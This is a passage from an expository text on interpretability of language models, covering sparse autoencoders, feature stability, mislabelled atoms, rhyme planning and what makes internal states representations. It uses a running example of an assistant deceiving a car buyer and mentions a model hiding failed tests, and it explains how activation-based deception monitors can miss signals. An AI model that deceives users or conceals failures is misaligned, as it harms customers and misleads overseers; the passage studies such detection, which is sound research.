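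To test completeness, they moved atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the atom carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the stitched SAE now counts it twice. They counted two atoms as a close match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). Atoms with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 atoms of the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On texts with that phrase, the smallest dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. So small dictionaries miss things, and failing to find an atom for something may only mean that the dictionary was too small.

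Enlarging the dictionary creates its own problems because training rewards sparsity. One is feature splitting. In earlier work, a small dictionary had one atom for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Larger dictionaries can also merge properties into a single unit, like the one for red cubes in the egg-and-cube example.

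Leask and colleagues looked for compounds by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE had to rebuild each of 49,152 atoms from a dictionary of 2,304 smaller parts, using about four per atom. An atom for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an atom's parts and asked it to pick the atom from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

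This is good evidence that many atoms in large dictionaries can be broken down further, but weaker evidence about the network itself. The parts explained only 55% of the variation among the atoms. And even if the Einstein vector is close to a sum of other vectors, the network may still treat Einstein as a unit, just as the next layer could treat u + v as a stored rube. Testing whether it does would require intervening on the parts.

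Sparsity can also cause feature absorption, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether a feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a dictionary with one atom for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but sparsity favors using fewer atoms. If the lion atom's direction already includes the L direction, the L atom can stay at zero. Anyone relying on the L atom would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "lion". Similarly, a general deception atom could be inactive on invented references if they had their own atom.

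### Different dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness more directly. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. They then paired the atoms of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if its atoms matched closely in both encoder and decoder.

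Only 42% of atoms were shared between two dictionaries trained with different seeds. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 atoms, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched atoms slowly, and with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of atoms still appeared in only one run. Many of these had sensible descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A team with only one dictionary can't know which interesting atoms another seed would have produced.

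According to *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, infinitely many dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. Training with a different seed can therefore produce a different dictionary, and which atoms change is more interesting than the fact that some do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, and calculated how often each atom of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. About 52% of atoms were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

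These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser rule that compares only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, so the better figures don't show that the problem has gone away.

Removing unstable atoms harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms to allow for how rarely they were active. Descriptions of unstable atoms mentioned a fragment of a word in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. Although the individual atoms changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of activation space.

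Gerasimov and colleagues show how that can happen with an artificial example. They created vectors from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well. Bhalla and colleagues point out that the same can happen with curved features, since an SAE can tile a circle starting from any point. In both cases, different seeds give different descriptions of the same real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains all instability in real models.

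Several newer kinds of SAE are more stable than TopK. These are their results on the same layer of GPT-2, at roughly similar levels of sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Active atoms | Variation explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

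HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom. The oldest type, ReLU with a penalty, is the most stable but reconstructs activations least accurately. Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable atoms in TopK dictionaries; their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A more promising approach was to pool atoms from several runs, keep those that reappeared most often, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard dictionary and had far fewer unstable atoms. Other groups have tried tying atoms to examples in the data, or training on text generated by the model.

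But a list can be stable without matching the features the network uses. All 96 SAEs had the same size and objective, so the objective could explain their agreement. If sparsity favours a single unit for red cubes over separate units for red and cube, every seed may produce that unit, regardless of what the next layer does with it. Agreement between seeds shows that an atom isn't an accident of one seed, but finding out whether the network uses it still requires an intervention.

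### Labels that look right

People can't label 100,000 atoms by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They give it texts on which an atom is active, and it describes what those texts have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which tokens in other texts the atom is active on, and researchers score the atom by how accurate the predictions are.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on untrained networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights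 but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

A likely explanation is that random networks preserve some of the structure of the text. The token "coffee" enters such a network as the same vector each time, and an SAE can devote an atom to whatever the network turns that vector into. The label "coffee" is then accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find that atoms in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random models mostly responded to one token or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they compared a trained GPT-2 with a random one. The share of atoms that were stable across seeds was much smaller in the random network, even though its labels could still score well.

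Labels can also be wrong about trained models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One atom in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". So the atom has a causal role consistent with its activity, but that role concerns spelling. Another atom, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on text about a photographer setting a camera's exposure.

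The same study includes a coffee atom, in layer 18, whose label fits its behaviour. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so their study can't show how common the bad labels are. The examples do show that a label such as "coffee" or "deception" is a hypothesis to test.

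### What a list is good for

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating an SAE's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". For example, someone removing a model's knowledge of one chemical may need an atom for that chemical, while someone sorting documents by subject may do better with one atom for chemistry.

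Claims that something exists hold up well on this view. "Llama 3.1 8B has a direction in layer 18 that responds to coffee in three languages and steers the model toward coffee" is true if there is one such direction. It stays true even if a dictionary trained with another seed lacks that direction, or a larger dictionary splits it into espresso and cappuccino. Such claims also don't require the strong form of the hypothesis. Whether a model has a direction shared by many kinds of deception is also a question about existence, so one good example would settle it.

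Questions about how many features a model has don't have clear answers. A model's representation of the number of characters in a line can be described as one curve, ten dictionary atoms or 150 averages, and a bigger dictionary may well increase the total. In 2024, Olah gave an informal estimate of how many features Claude might have. His team had extracted 13 million, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude could also talk about small coffee shops and street intersections there, presumably at least a hundred per neighbourhood, so he suggested that at least two orders of magnitude more features were missing, which would make more than a billion. But the estimate assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each coffee shop it can talk about. If Smith is right, a model could talk about a coffee shop without having a feature for it, and the number of things it can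 talk about would be a poor guide to the number of its features.

The plan to make a model safe by cataloguing its features depends on even more assumptions. To conclude that a model won't deceive anyone because no dangerous atom is active, a safety team would need a dictionary that leaves out nothing important, labels that are right in every context, and atoms that are active whenever their concept is present. Missing atoms, the coffin example and absorption are counterexamples to these three requirements, respectively. The team would also need the strong form of the hypothesis to be true, because a list of directions can't include a tendency to deceive that has no direction. There is also no agreed test for whether the catalogue is complete. Anthropic once thought that a dictionary of about 34 million atoms was orders of magnitude too small, but Ronge and colleagues note that it didn't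 say precisely what a complete set would be.

An incomplete catalogue can still be useful for finding problems. For example, a team might find an atom that is active when a model hides failed tests, and find that suppressing it makes the model report them. But if the team finds no such atom, it has learned only that it didn't find one using one method, with one dictionary size at one layer, in the texts it used.

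## Where and when a feature is active

Even after deciding which direction or curve to call the deception feature, a researcher has to specify a token position and a layer to ask whether it is active. The sentence "The car has never been in an accident, says the seller" has twelve tokens if each word and the comma counts as one. A model with 60 layers has a residual stream at each position after each layer, so a researcher could measure the feature in 720 places. In a chat of 500 tokens, there are 30,000. "The deception feature is active" could mean that the reading is high at one of these places, at most of them, or on average.

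An address consists of a layer and a position, and positions don't always match across models. In *Where's the Plan?*, a study of how models write rhymes, Ma and Rui (2026) number positions from the line break at the end of a verse. Gemma-3 treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat them as one. A finding about "the comma" in Gemma-3 therefore has no exact counterpart in the other two.

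### Which way information can travel

Let h(ℓ, i) be the stream at position i after layer ℓ. Attention in each layer reads only the current and earlier positions, and it reads them as the layer below left them. So

h(ℓ, i) depends only on h(ℓ−1, 1), h(ℓ−1, 2), …, h(ℓ−1, i)

Applying this repeatedly shows that what the network computes at layer m and position k can affect layer ℓ at position i only if ℓ is greater than m and i is at least k. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and can move forward to later positions, but it never moves to lower layers or earlier positions.

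In the sentence about the car, "accident" is the eighth token. A result that first appears there after layer 40 can affect layers 41 to 60 at positions 8 to 12, which is 100 of the 720 places. It can't affect layer 10 at "seller", even though "seller" comes later in the sentence.

In a language model of the kind described here, attention can't move information back to earlier positions. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, an informal introduction, overlooks this when it describes attention as passing information both forwards and backwards. Its example is a text that mentions a black swan and a grey goose and then continues "I fed the black". In its account, attention moves the information about the swan back to the first "black", and the second "black" picks it up there. The model can't do this, because the first "black" comes before "swan". Instead, the position of "swan" can record that the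 previous word was "black", and attention at the second "black" can then find a position with that record and copy "swan" from it.

A later layer's result can reach earlier layers only through a sampled token. Suppose layer 45 detects that the claim about the car contradicts the seller's notes. Layers 46 and above can use this result at every later position, but layer 10 can't use it until the model writes something that reflects it, such as "however". Little information passes this way. Even with a vocabulary as large as MiniMax-M2's, a token carries at most about 17.6 bits, while the residual stream it came from has thousands of numbers.

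This also limits how many consecutive steps a model can take before writing a token. If each step needs the result of the one before, a 60-layer model has at most 60 layers to work through them before choosing the next token, however long the text is. Extra positions let the model do more work in parallel without lengthening this chain. The model can lengthen it by writing out intermediate steps, because each written token is fed back in at the bottom layer.

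The engineer investigating the used-car reply can use the rule to exclude some explanations. The seller's notes come before the customer's question, so activations at the notes can't depend on what the customer asked. A high deception reading there might be a response to the notes themselves or to an earlier instruction to hide faults. The model can combine the notes with the full question only from the end of the question onward.

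### What a single position can represent

Later text can't change earlier activations, so those at "accident" never reflect that the claim comes from the seller. If the model treats the car as undamaged at "accident" and the claim as doubtful at "seller", a search across all positions for what the model "believes" about the car will find both states in the same pass.

For the same reason, two occurrences of the same word can have quite different activations. Both start from the same embedding, but attention adds information that depends on the text before each one. The activations for "accident" in the seller's notes and in the assistant's reply may have little in common after the first few layers.

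A network may store properties of a whole clause at a token unrelated to them, such as the comma that ends the clause. The comma means little by itself, but the activations at its position can carry information from all the preceding text. A researcher who checks only the meaningful words can miss this information.

Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this problem. If the deception reading is 6 at the comma and 0 at the other eleven positions, the average is 0.5, and a monitor with a threshold of 1 isn't triggered. In another twelve-token text, a reading of 60 at the word "lie" in a quotation would raise the average to 5 and make the whole passage look deceptive.

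Averaging can also lose information about which properties go together. In the example of the eggs and cubes, u is the direction for red and v is the direction for cube. A text about a red egg and a blue cube might have the vectors u − v and −u + v at two positions, while a text about a red cube and a blue egg would have u + v and −u − v. Both pairs average to zero, so the average can't distinguish the two texts. Similarly, an average with high readings for "false claim" and "accident" may come from a lie about the mileage and a truthful remark about an accident.

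### The rhyme at the end of the line

The best-known example of information stored on an unexpected token comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected that the model had improvised, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. It could also have chosen a possible rhyming word in advance and written the line towards it.

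To find out, they trained a replacement network with units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which units contributed to the word "rabbit". Important ones were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They included features for "rabbit" and for "habit", another rhyme. The researchers then intervened on the original model:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", at one position at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.
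- When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, the earlier words changed too. The line no longer led up to a comparison with an animal, and "habit" could follow naturally.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem about moonlight continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, but it doesn't establish how often. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model hadn't planned in the others, or their tool failed to detect the plan. They also say the tool gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their case studies from the successes.

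Lindsey and colleagues report that these planning features were active only at the line break. Whether the model was thinking of a rabbit when it wrote "starving" therefore depends on what "thinking of a rabbit" means. These features were not active at the position where the model chose that word, but a rabbit feature active somewhere in the pass may well have influenced the choice.

### The same test on other models

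Other researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, because its weights aren't public. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

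Ma and Rui compared reading with patching in fourteen models from three families. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. For the patching test, they took two first lines that differed in the final word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from the run on one into the run on the other. They then counted how often the second line followed the copied rhyme. These are the results for four of the models when they patched every layer at one position:

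| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly uses the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers. Around layer 30 its effect fell sharply, while the effect of patching the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer from the rhyme word to the line break. When only what these heads carried between the two positions was changed, 57% of the lines followed the copied rhyme. Patching the comma between the two positions had almost no effect.

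The test used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90% at layer 33, so the percentages are rough. But the difference between the models is far too large to be noise, and steering gave the same pattern.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can find the rhyme at the line break, although changing the line break hardly affects the poem. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy information there from the rhyme word without any later step using it. The claim that the rhyme feature "is active at the line break" is therefore true of all three large models if it means that a probe can find the rhyme there, but the evidence supports it only for Gemma if it means that the model uses that information.

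### What counts as planning

A model can look back at "fright" when it needs a rhyme without having a plan, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal state that stands for a later word and causes the model to produce it, and this state must also shape the words that lead up to it. Predicting a later word from the activations isn't enough to show planning, because a probe can also predict many future tokens when a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, which doesn't require a plan.

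Researchers tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The model with 14 billion weights got over 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the larger models, features for the coming noun were active at "is". Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped in cases the model had got wrong. These results meet both conditions, though the plan reaches only one word ahead.

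Hanna and Ameisen found that when writing couplets, even the larger Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but rarely wrote the line to lead up to it. Maar and colleagues, however, conclude that such planning is universal in models with about 1 billion weights or more. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had each model supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading up to it.

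Part of the disagreement is about what the model plans. Maar and colleagues measure whether a line leads towards a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", while Hanna and Ameisen look for features that represent one particular word. A general tendency towards "-ight" could affect the wording without the model having chosen "night". The evidence for Qwen fits this weaker preparation better than a plan like Haiku's.

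### Preparing for later tokens, or helping them by accident

Planning a rhyme is a special case. It is less obvious whether models prepare for later tokens in ordinary text, since developers first train them to predict the next token. Training adds up the errors at all positions, and later positions can use what the model computed at earlier ones. Training can therefore reward a computation at position 9 that helps only with the prediction at position 12.

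*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for activations that are useful later, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Under pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it isn't useful for the next token. Under breadcrumbs, whatever is most useful for the next token also happens to be useful for later ones.

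They separated pre-caching from breadcrumbs by changing the training. In what they call myopic training, each position still reads the earlier ones, but training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction there. A myopic network can benefit from breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. They can therefore measure how much pre-caching helps by how much worse a myopic network predicts than an ordinary one.

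They first built a task in which it helps to compute values in advance. The network receives a random number x at each position. At randomly chosen positions it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and at the others it has to repeat x. The efficient solution is to compute sin(10x) as each number arrives, before it is needed, and add up the results later. Networks with ordinary training did this, and probes detected sin(10x) for the current number after the first layer. When three positions in ten required a sum, these networks had an error of 0.003. The myopic networks had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 they would have got by always answering zero.

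The difference was much smaller on real text. With GPT-2's architecture, the ordinary model had a prediction loss of 3.28 and the myopic model had 3.40 (lower is better). A model that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. This favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but GPT-2 is a very small model by today's standards, and the texts were only 64 tokens long. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

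Later research has mostly supported this mixed result. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines features of Gemma 2, a newer model from Google. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict tokens further ahead and compared how much it relied on each feature with how far the feature seemed to be a product of pre-caching. At every distance they tried, the more pre-cached features contributed less. So most of what lets a probe predict a few tokens ahead in ordinary text is probably breadcrumbs.

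This is consistent with the rhyme experiments, because a plan that exists only at line breaks in poems would hardly affect an average over general text. Ma and Rui's probes could barely predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, but they did much better on rhymes at about the same distance. The task matters in artificial settings too. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from a formal grammar mostly computed information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network held information about steps much further ahead.

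### Tracking a hidden process

Some of what a model computes at a position isn't about any particular word, past or future. Suppose that a machine prints only the letters "a" and "b" and has two settings, which it never changes. On the quiet setting it prints "a" 80% of the time, and on the busy setting 40%. An observer who sees only the letters and starts with even odds should update like this:

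| Letters so far | Probability of the quiet setting |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| a | 67% |
| aa | 80% |
| aab | 57% |

A network has to track this probability, or something equivalent, to predict the next letter well. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment with a more complicated process, called Mess3, that moves among three hidden states. The right belief is then three probabilities that add up to one, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on the output of the process, recorded its residual stream at every position, and found a linear map from the stream to the triangle that produced a close match to the predicted fractal.

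This finding makes it harder to say what an activation at a token is about. The stream at the final "b" would represent 57% in "aab" and 10% in "bb". The token is the same in both, but each percentage is a fact about the machine given everything it has printed.

A belief about the process also gives probabilities for all later letters, so a network that computes it to predict the next letter also produces information useful for predicting the rest. Testing whether chat models track anything like this is harder, because nobody can write down the correct beliefs about the hidden causes of ordinary text.

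### A new computation for each token, or one process

These results are relevant to two ways of picturing how a model writes a long reply. In one, the model starts again from the text for each token. In the other, a single process extends over the whole reply, and later steps can use earlier results.

The key-value cache seems to support the second picture, because it stores results from earlier positions. But the software can always recompute the cache from the text, which seems to support the first.

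Recomputation rules out a hidden store of information beyond the text and weights, but it doesn't show whether later steps use earlier results. When the software recomputes everything, it also recomputes the state at the line break, and later positions use that state just as they would use a cached copy. With or without the cache, Gemma-3-27B uses a result from the line break several words later, while Qwen3-32B seems to go back to the rhyme word.

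Keeping or deleting the cache can change the effect of an intervention. Suppose a researcher steers Haiku towards "green" at the line break and stops once the model has written "Upon the". If the software keeps the cache, the altered keys and values remain, and the line may well end in "green". If the software deletes the cache and recomputes it without steering, the line break returns to its normal state, and only the words "Upon the" remain from the intervention.

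The rhyme in Gemma-3-27B is better described as one process, because the model stores a result once and uses it later. This description needs qualifying, though, because the lower layers can't use what the upper layers have computed. At each new token, they have only the text and the lower-layer results from earlier positions. A conclusion that first appears at layer 45 is therefore never available below layer 46 unless the model outputs it as text.

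"The feature stayed active throughout the reply" can therefore describe three situations. The network may compute the property anew at every position, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the number of characters in a line. It may compute the property at one position and read it from there later, as with the planned rhyme, so the feature's activation can be zero at later positions. Or the property may be recorded only in the words, and the network works it out from them again when necessary.

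A monitor that checks only the newest token would catch the first kind of persistence and could miss the other two. If the engineer suspects that the assistant settled on the false claim before it began to reply, the end of the customer's question is a good place to test first. The engineer could replace the activations there with those from a run in which the assistant answers honestly, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and see whether the reply mentions the accident. If it does, the activations there influenced the reply, even if the deception reading is zero at every word the customer saw. The test can't establish that the replaced activations were about deception, because the two runs may differ there in other ways.

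## What makes an internal state be about something

If patching the activations at the end of the customer's question makes the assistant mention the accident, those activations influenced the reply. The engineer also needs to know what they were about to tell whether the assistant lied or made a mistake. If they represented the car as damaged while the assistant wrote that it had never been in an accident, the reply looks like a lie. If they represented the car as undamaged, the model probably misread the seller's notes, though calling this a mistake assumes that an internal state can be wrong about a car.

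"The model represents X" can mean that the activations carry information about X, so that someone could work out X from them. It can mean that the network also uses this information, or that some internal state has X as its content and so can be false.

### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these claims into three criteria: information, use and misrepresentation. A made-up network, loosely based on her examples, makes the differences easy to see. It reads the start of a sentence and has to choose between "is" and "are". Just before the verb, its activations consist of two numbers. The number a is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The number b is +1 if the text is about a family and −1 if it isn't. The rest of the network computes

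logit("are") − logit("is") = 4.6a

and ignores b. A researcher who changes the two numbers gets these results:

| Start of the sentence | Change | a | Probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | none | −1 | 99% |
| The man | set b to 0 | −1 | 99% |
| The man | set a to 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The man with the children | none | +1 | 1% |
| The man with the children | set a to −1 | −1 | 99% |

A probe can read both numbers perfectly, so the activations carry information about families as well as about grammar. But the network doesn't use b. In the fourth row, an earlier layer has misidentified "children" as the subject. The network then uses a as usual and produces the wrong verb. Correcting a corrects the verb.

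Information is the easiest criterion to meet. Harding measures it in bits, as the drop in uncertainty about a property Z when someone learns the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If half of all subjects are plural, the entropy H(Z) of the subject's grammatical number Z is one bit. A probe that predicts Z from the activations h has an average loss of at least H(Z | h), so if its loss is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the subject's number.

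*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) explains why this is a weak result. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, the activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, because processing neither loses information about the sentence nor adds any. A powerful enough probe could therefore find almost any property of the text, including ones the network never computes. Many researchers use only simple probes for this reason. Harding instead favors them because a simple probe is a plausible stand-in for how later layers read the activations.

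To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding asks for an intervention that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain and leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. The intervention must also make the output worse in the expected way. For example, an intervention might aim to remove information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the output changes from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses this information. If it changes to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output is worse, but the verb still agrees with a singular subject, so the intervention has probably damaged the information about tense.

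Harding treats her test as an ideal that real experiments approximate, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. If no intervention can change one property without changing another, she allows that it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent.

As an example of misrepresentation, she imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would push the activations towards "noun", leave everything else unchanged, and see whether BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

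### What fixes the content

In the made-up network, the number a could stand for "the subject is plural" or for "the nearest noun is plural". After "The man with the children", only the second is true, so whether the network has made an internal error depends on which one a stands for. Neither the probe nor the intervention has settled that.

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes an internal state be about something, and Goldstein and Levinstein review the main ones in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Fred Dretske started from information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state. Information in this sense can't be false, so to allow for error he appealed to what the state indicated while the system was learning. Jerry Fodor required representations to cause behaviour.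 Structural theories require them to mirror the structure of what they represent, as a map does. Teleosemantic theories require that a selection process, such as evolution, gave the state its function.

Training is a kind of selection process. It rewarded the made-up network for verbs that agree with their subjects, so a teleosemantic theory would probably imply that *a* stands for the subject's number and that the fourth row is an error. Someone could object that *a* really tracked the nearest noun throughout training. Harding avoids this dispute by having the researcher specify the task. A state is then incorrect if it leads the rest of the network to treat the input as something it isn't, which usually makes the network do worse at that task.

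*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's test makes claims about representation less general, because it shows only that a system represents a property for a particular task. A researcher who finds that a model represents plurals when choosing verbs would need a new test to show that it also represents them when translating. The paper also leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. It may be right to leave it off, but the engineer still needs states that can be false to distinguish a mistake from a lie.

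Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet the main conditions in all these theories, and that the evidence for internal representations is strong. They consider it an open question whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

### The Othello networks

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

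The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or blank. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. By itself, this is evidence only that the activations carry information about the board. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe might have computed some of the position itself. This is a real concern because the probes were small non-linear networks, although they did much worse on a transformer with random weights.

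The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, for example from black to white, and let the rest of the forward pass run. The network then predicted mostly moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't simply have been recalling a similar game. The result satisfies Harding's use criterion well, and the altered activations were in effect false representations of the real game.

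Later research disputed what the network represents. Linear probes for black and white had failed on more than a fifth of squares, which suggested that the board wasn't stored along directions. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked very well when they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A little algebra explains why. Let m be +1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

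colour = m × t

where +1 is black and −1 is white. If the network stores m along one direction, a black disc gives +1 on that direction on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A linear probe trained on both kinds of turn can't read the colour from it. The researchers had a good method and the wrong concept. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this as a warning that researchers can easily project their own categories onto a network.

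A second dispute is about how the network computes the board. In 2024, other researchers described its neurons as applying many narrow rules, each of which updates a few squares in particular circumstances. Such a procedure can still produce an accurate board that later layers use, even though it is messier than the algorithm a programmer would write.

In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined how Othello models extend what they have learned to new tasks. The models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. A probe may therefore be able to read every square even though the model is guided mostly by which moves are legal. The claim "It has a model of the board" is well supported if it means that the network uses information about squares to choose moves, but less so if it means that the network would use the whole board for any new task.

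### From concepts to beliefs

Each Othello probe looked for a complete proposition, such as "the disc on D4 is white". A feature for white wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't specify a square. Questions about honesty also involve propositions. The engineer wants to know whether the model represented the car as having been in an accident, but the concept of an accident is active either way.

Researchers have looked for propositions in language models for some years. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses short texts in which the situation changes from sentence to sentence. After each sentence, every proposition about the situation is true, false or undetermined, and a probe is trained to predict these values from the activations. For example, "the chest is empty" might be true and "the chest contains a key" false.

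A state that marks a proposition as true is still not necessarily a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The examples in the last column apply them to the used car:

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer | "Cars have wheels" reads as true |
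| Coherence | The readings respect logic and don't depend on wording | "The car was in an accident" and "the car was never in an accident" read as opposites |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | A probe trained on cities also works on cars |
| Use | The state plays the part of a belief in producing the output | Changing the reading changes the advice the customer gets |

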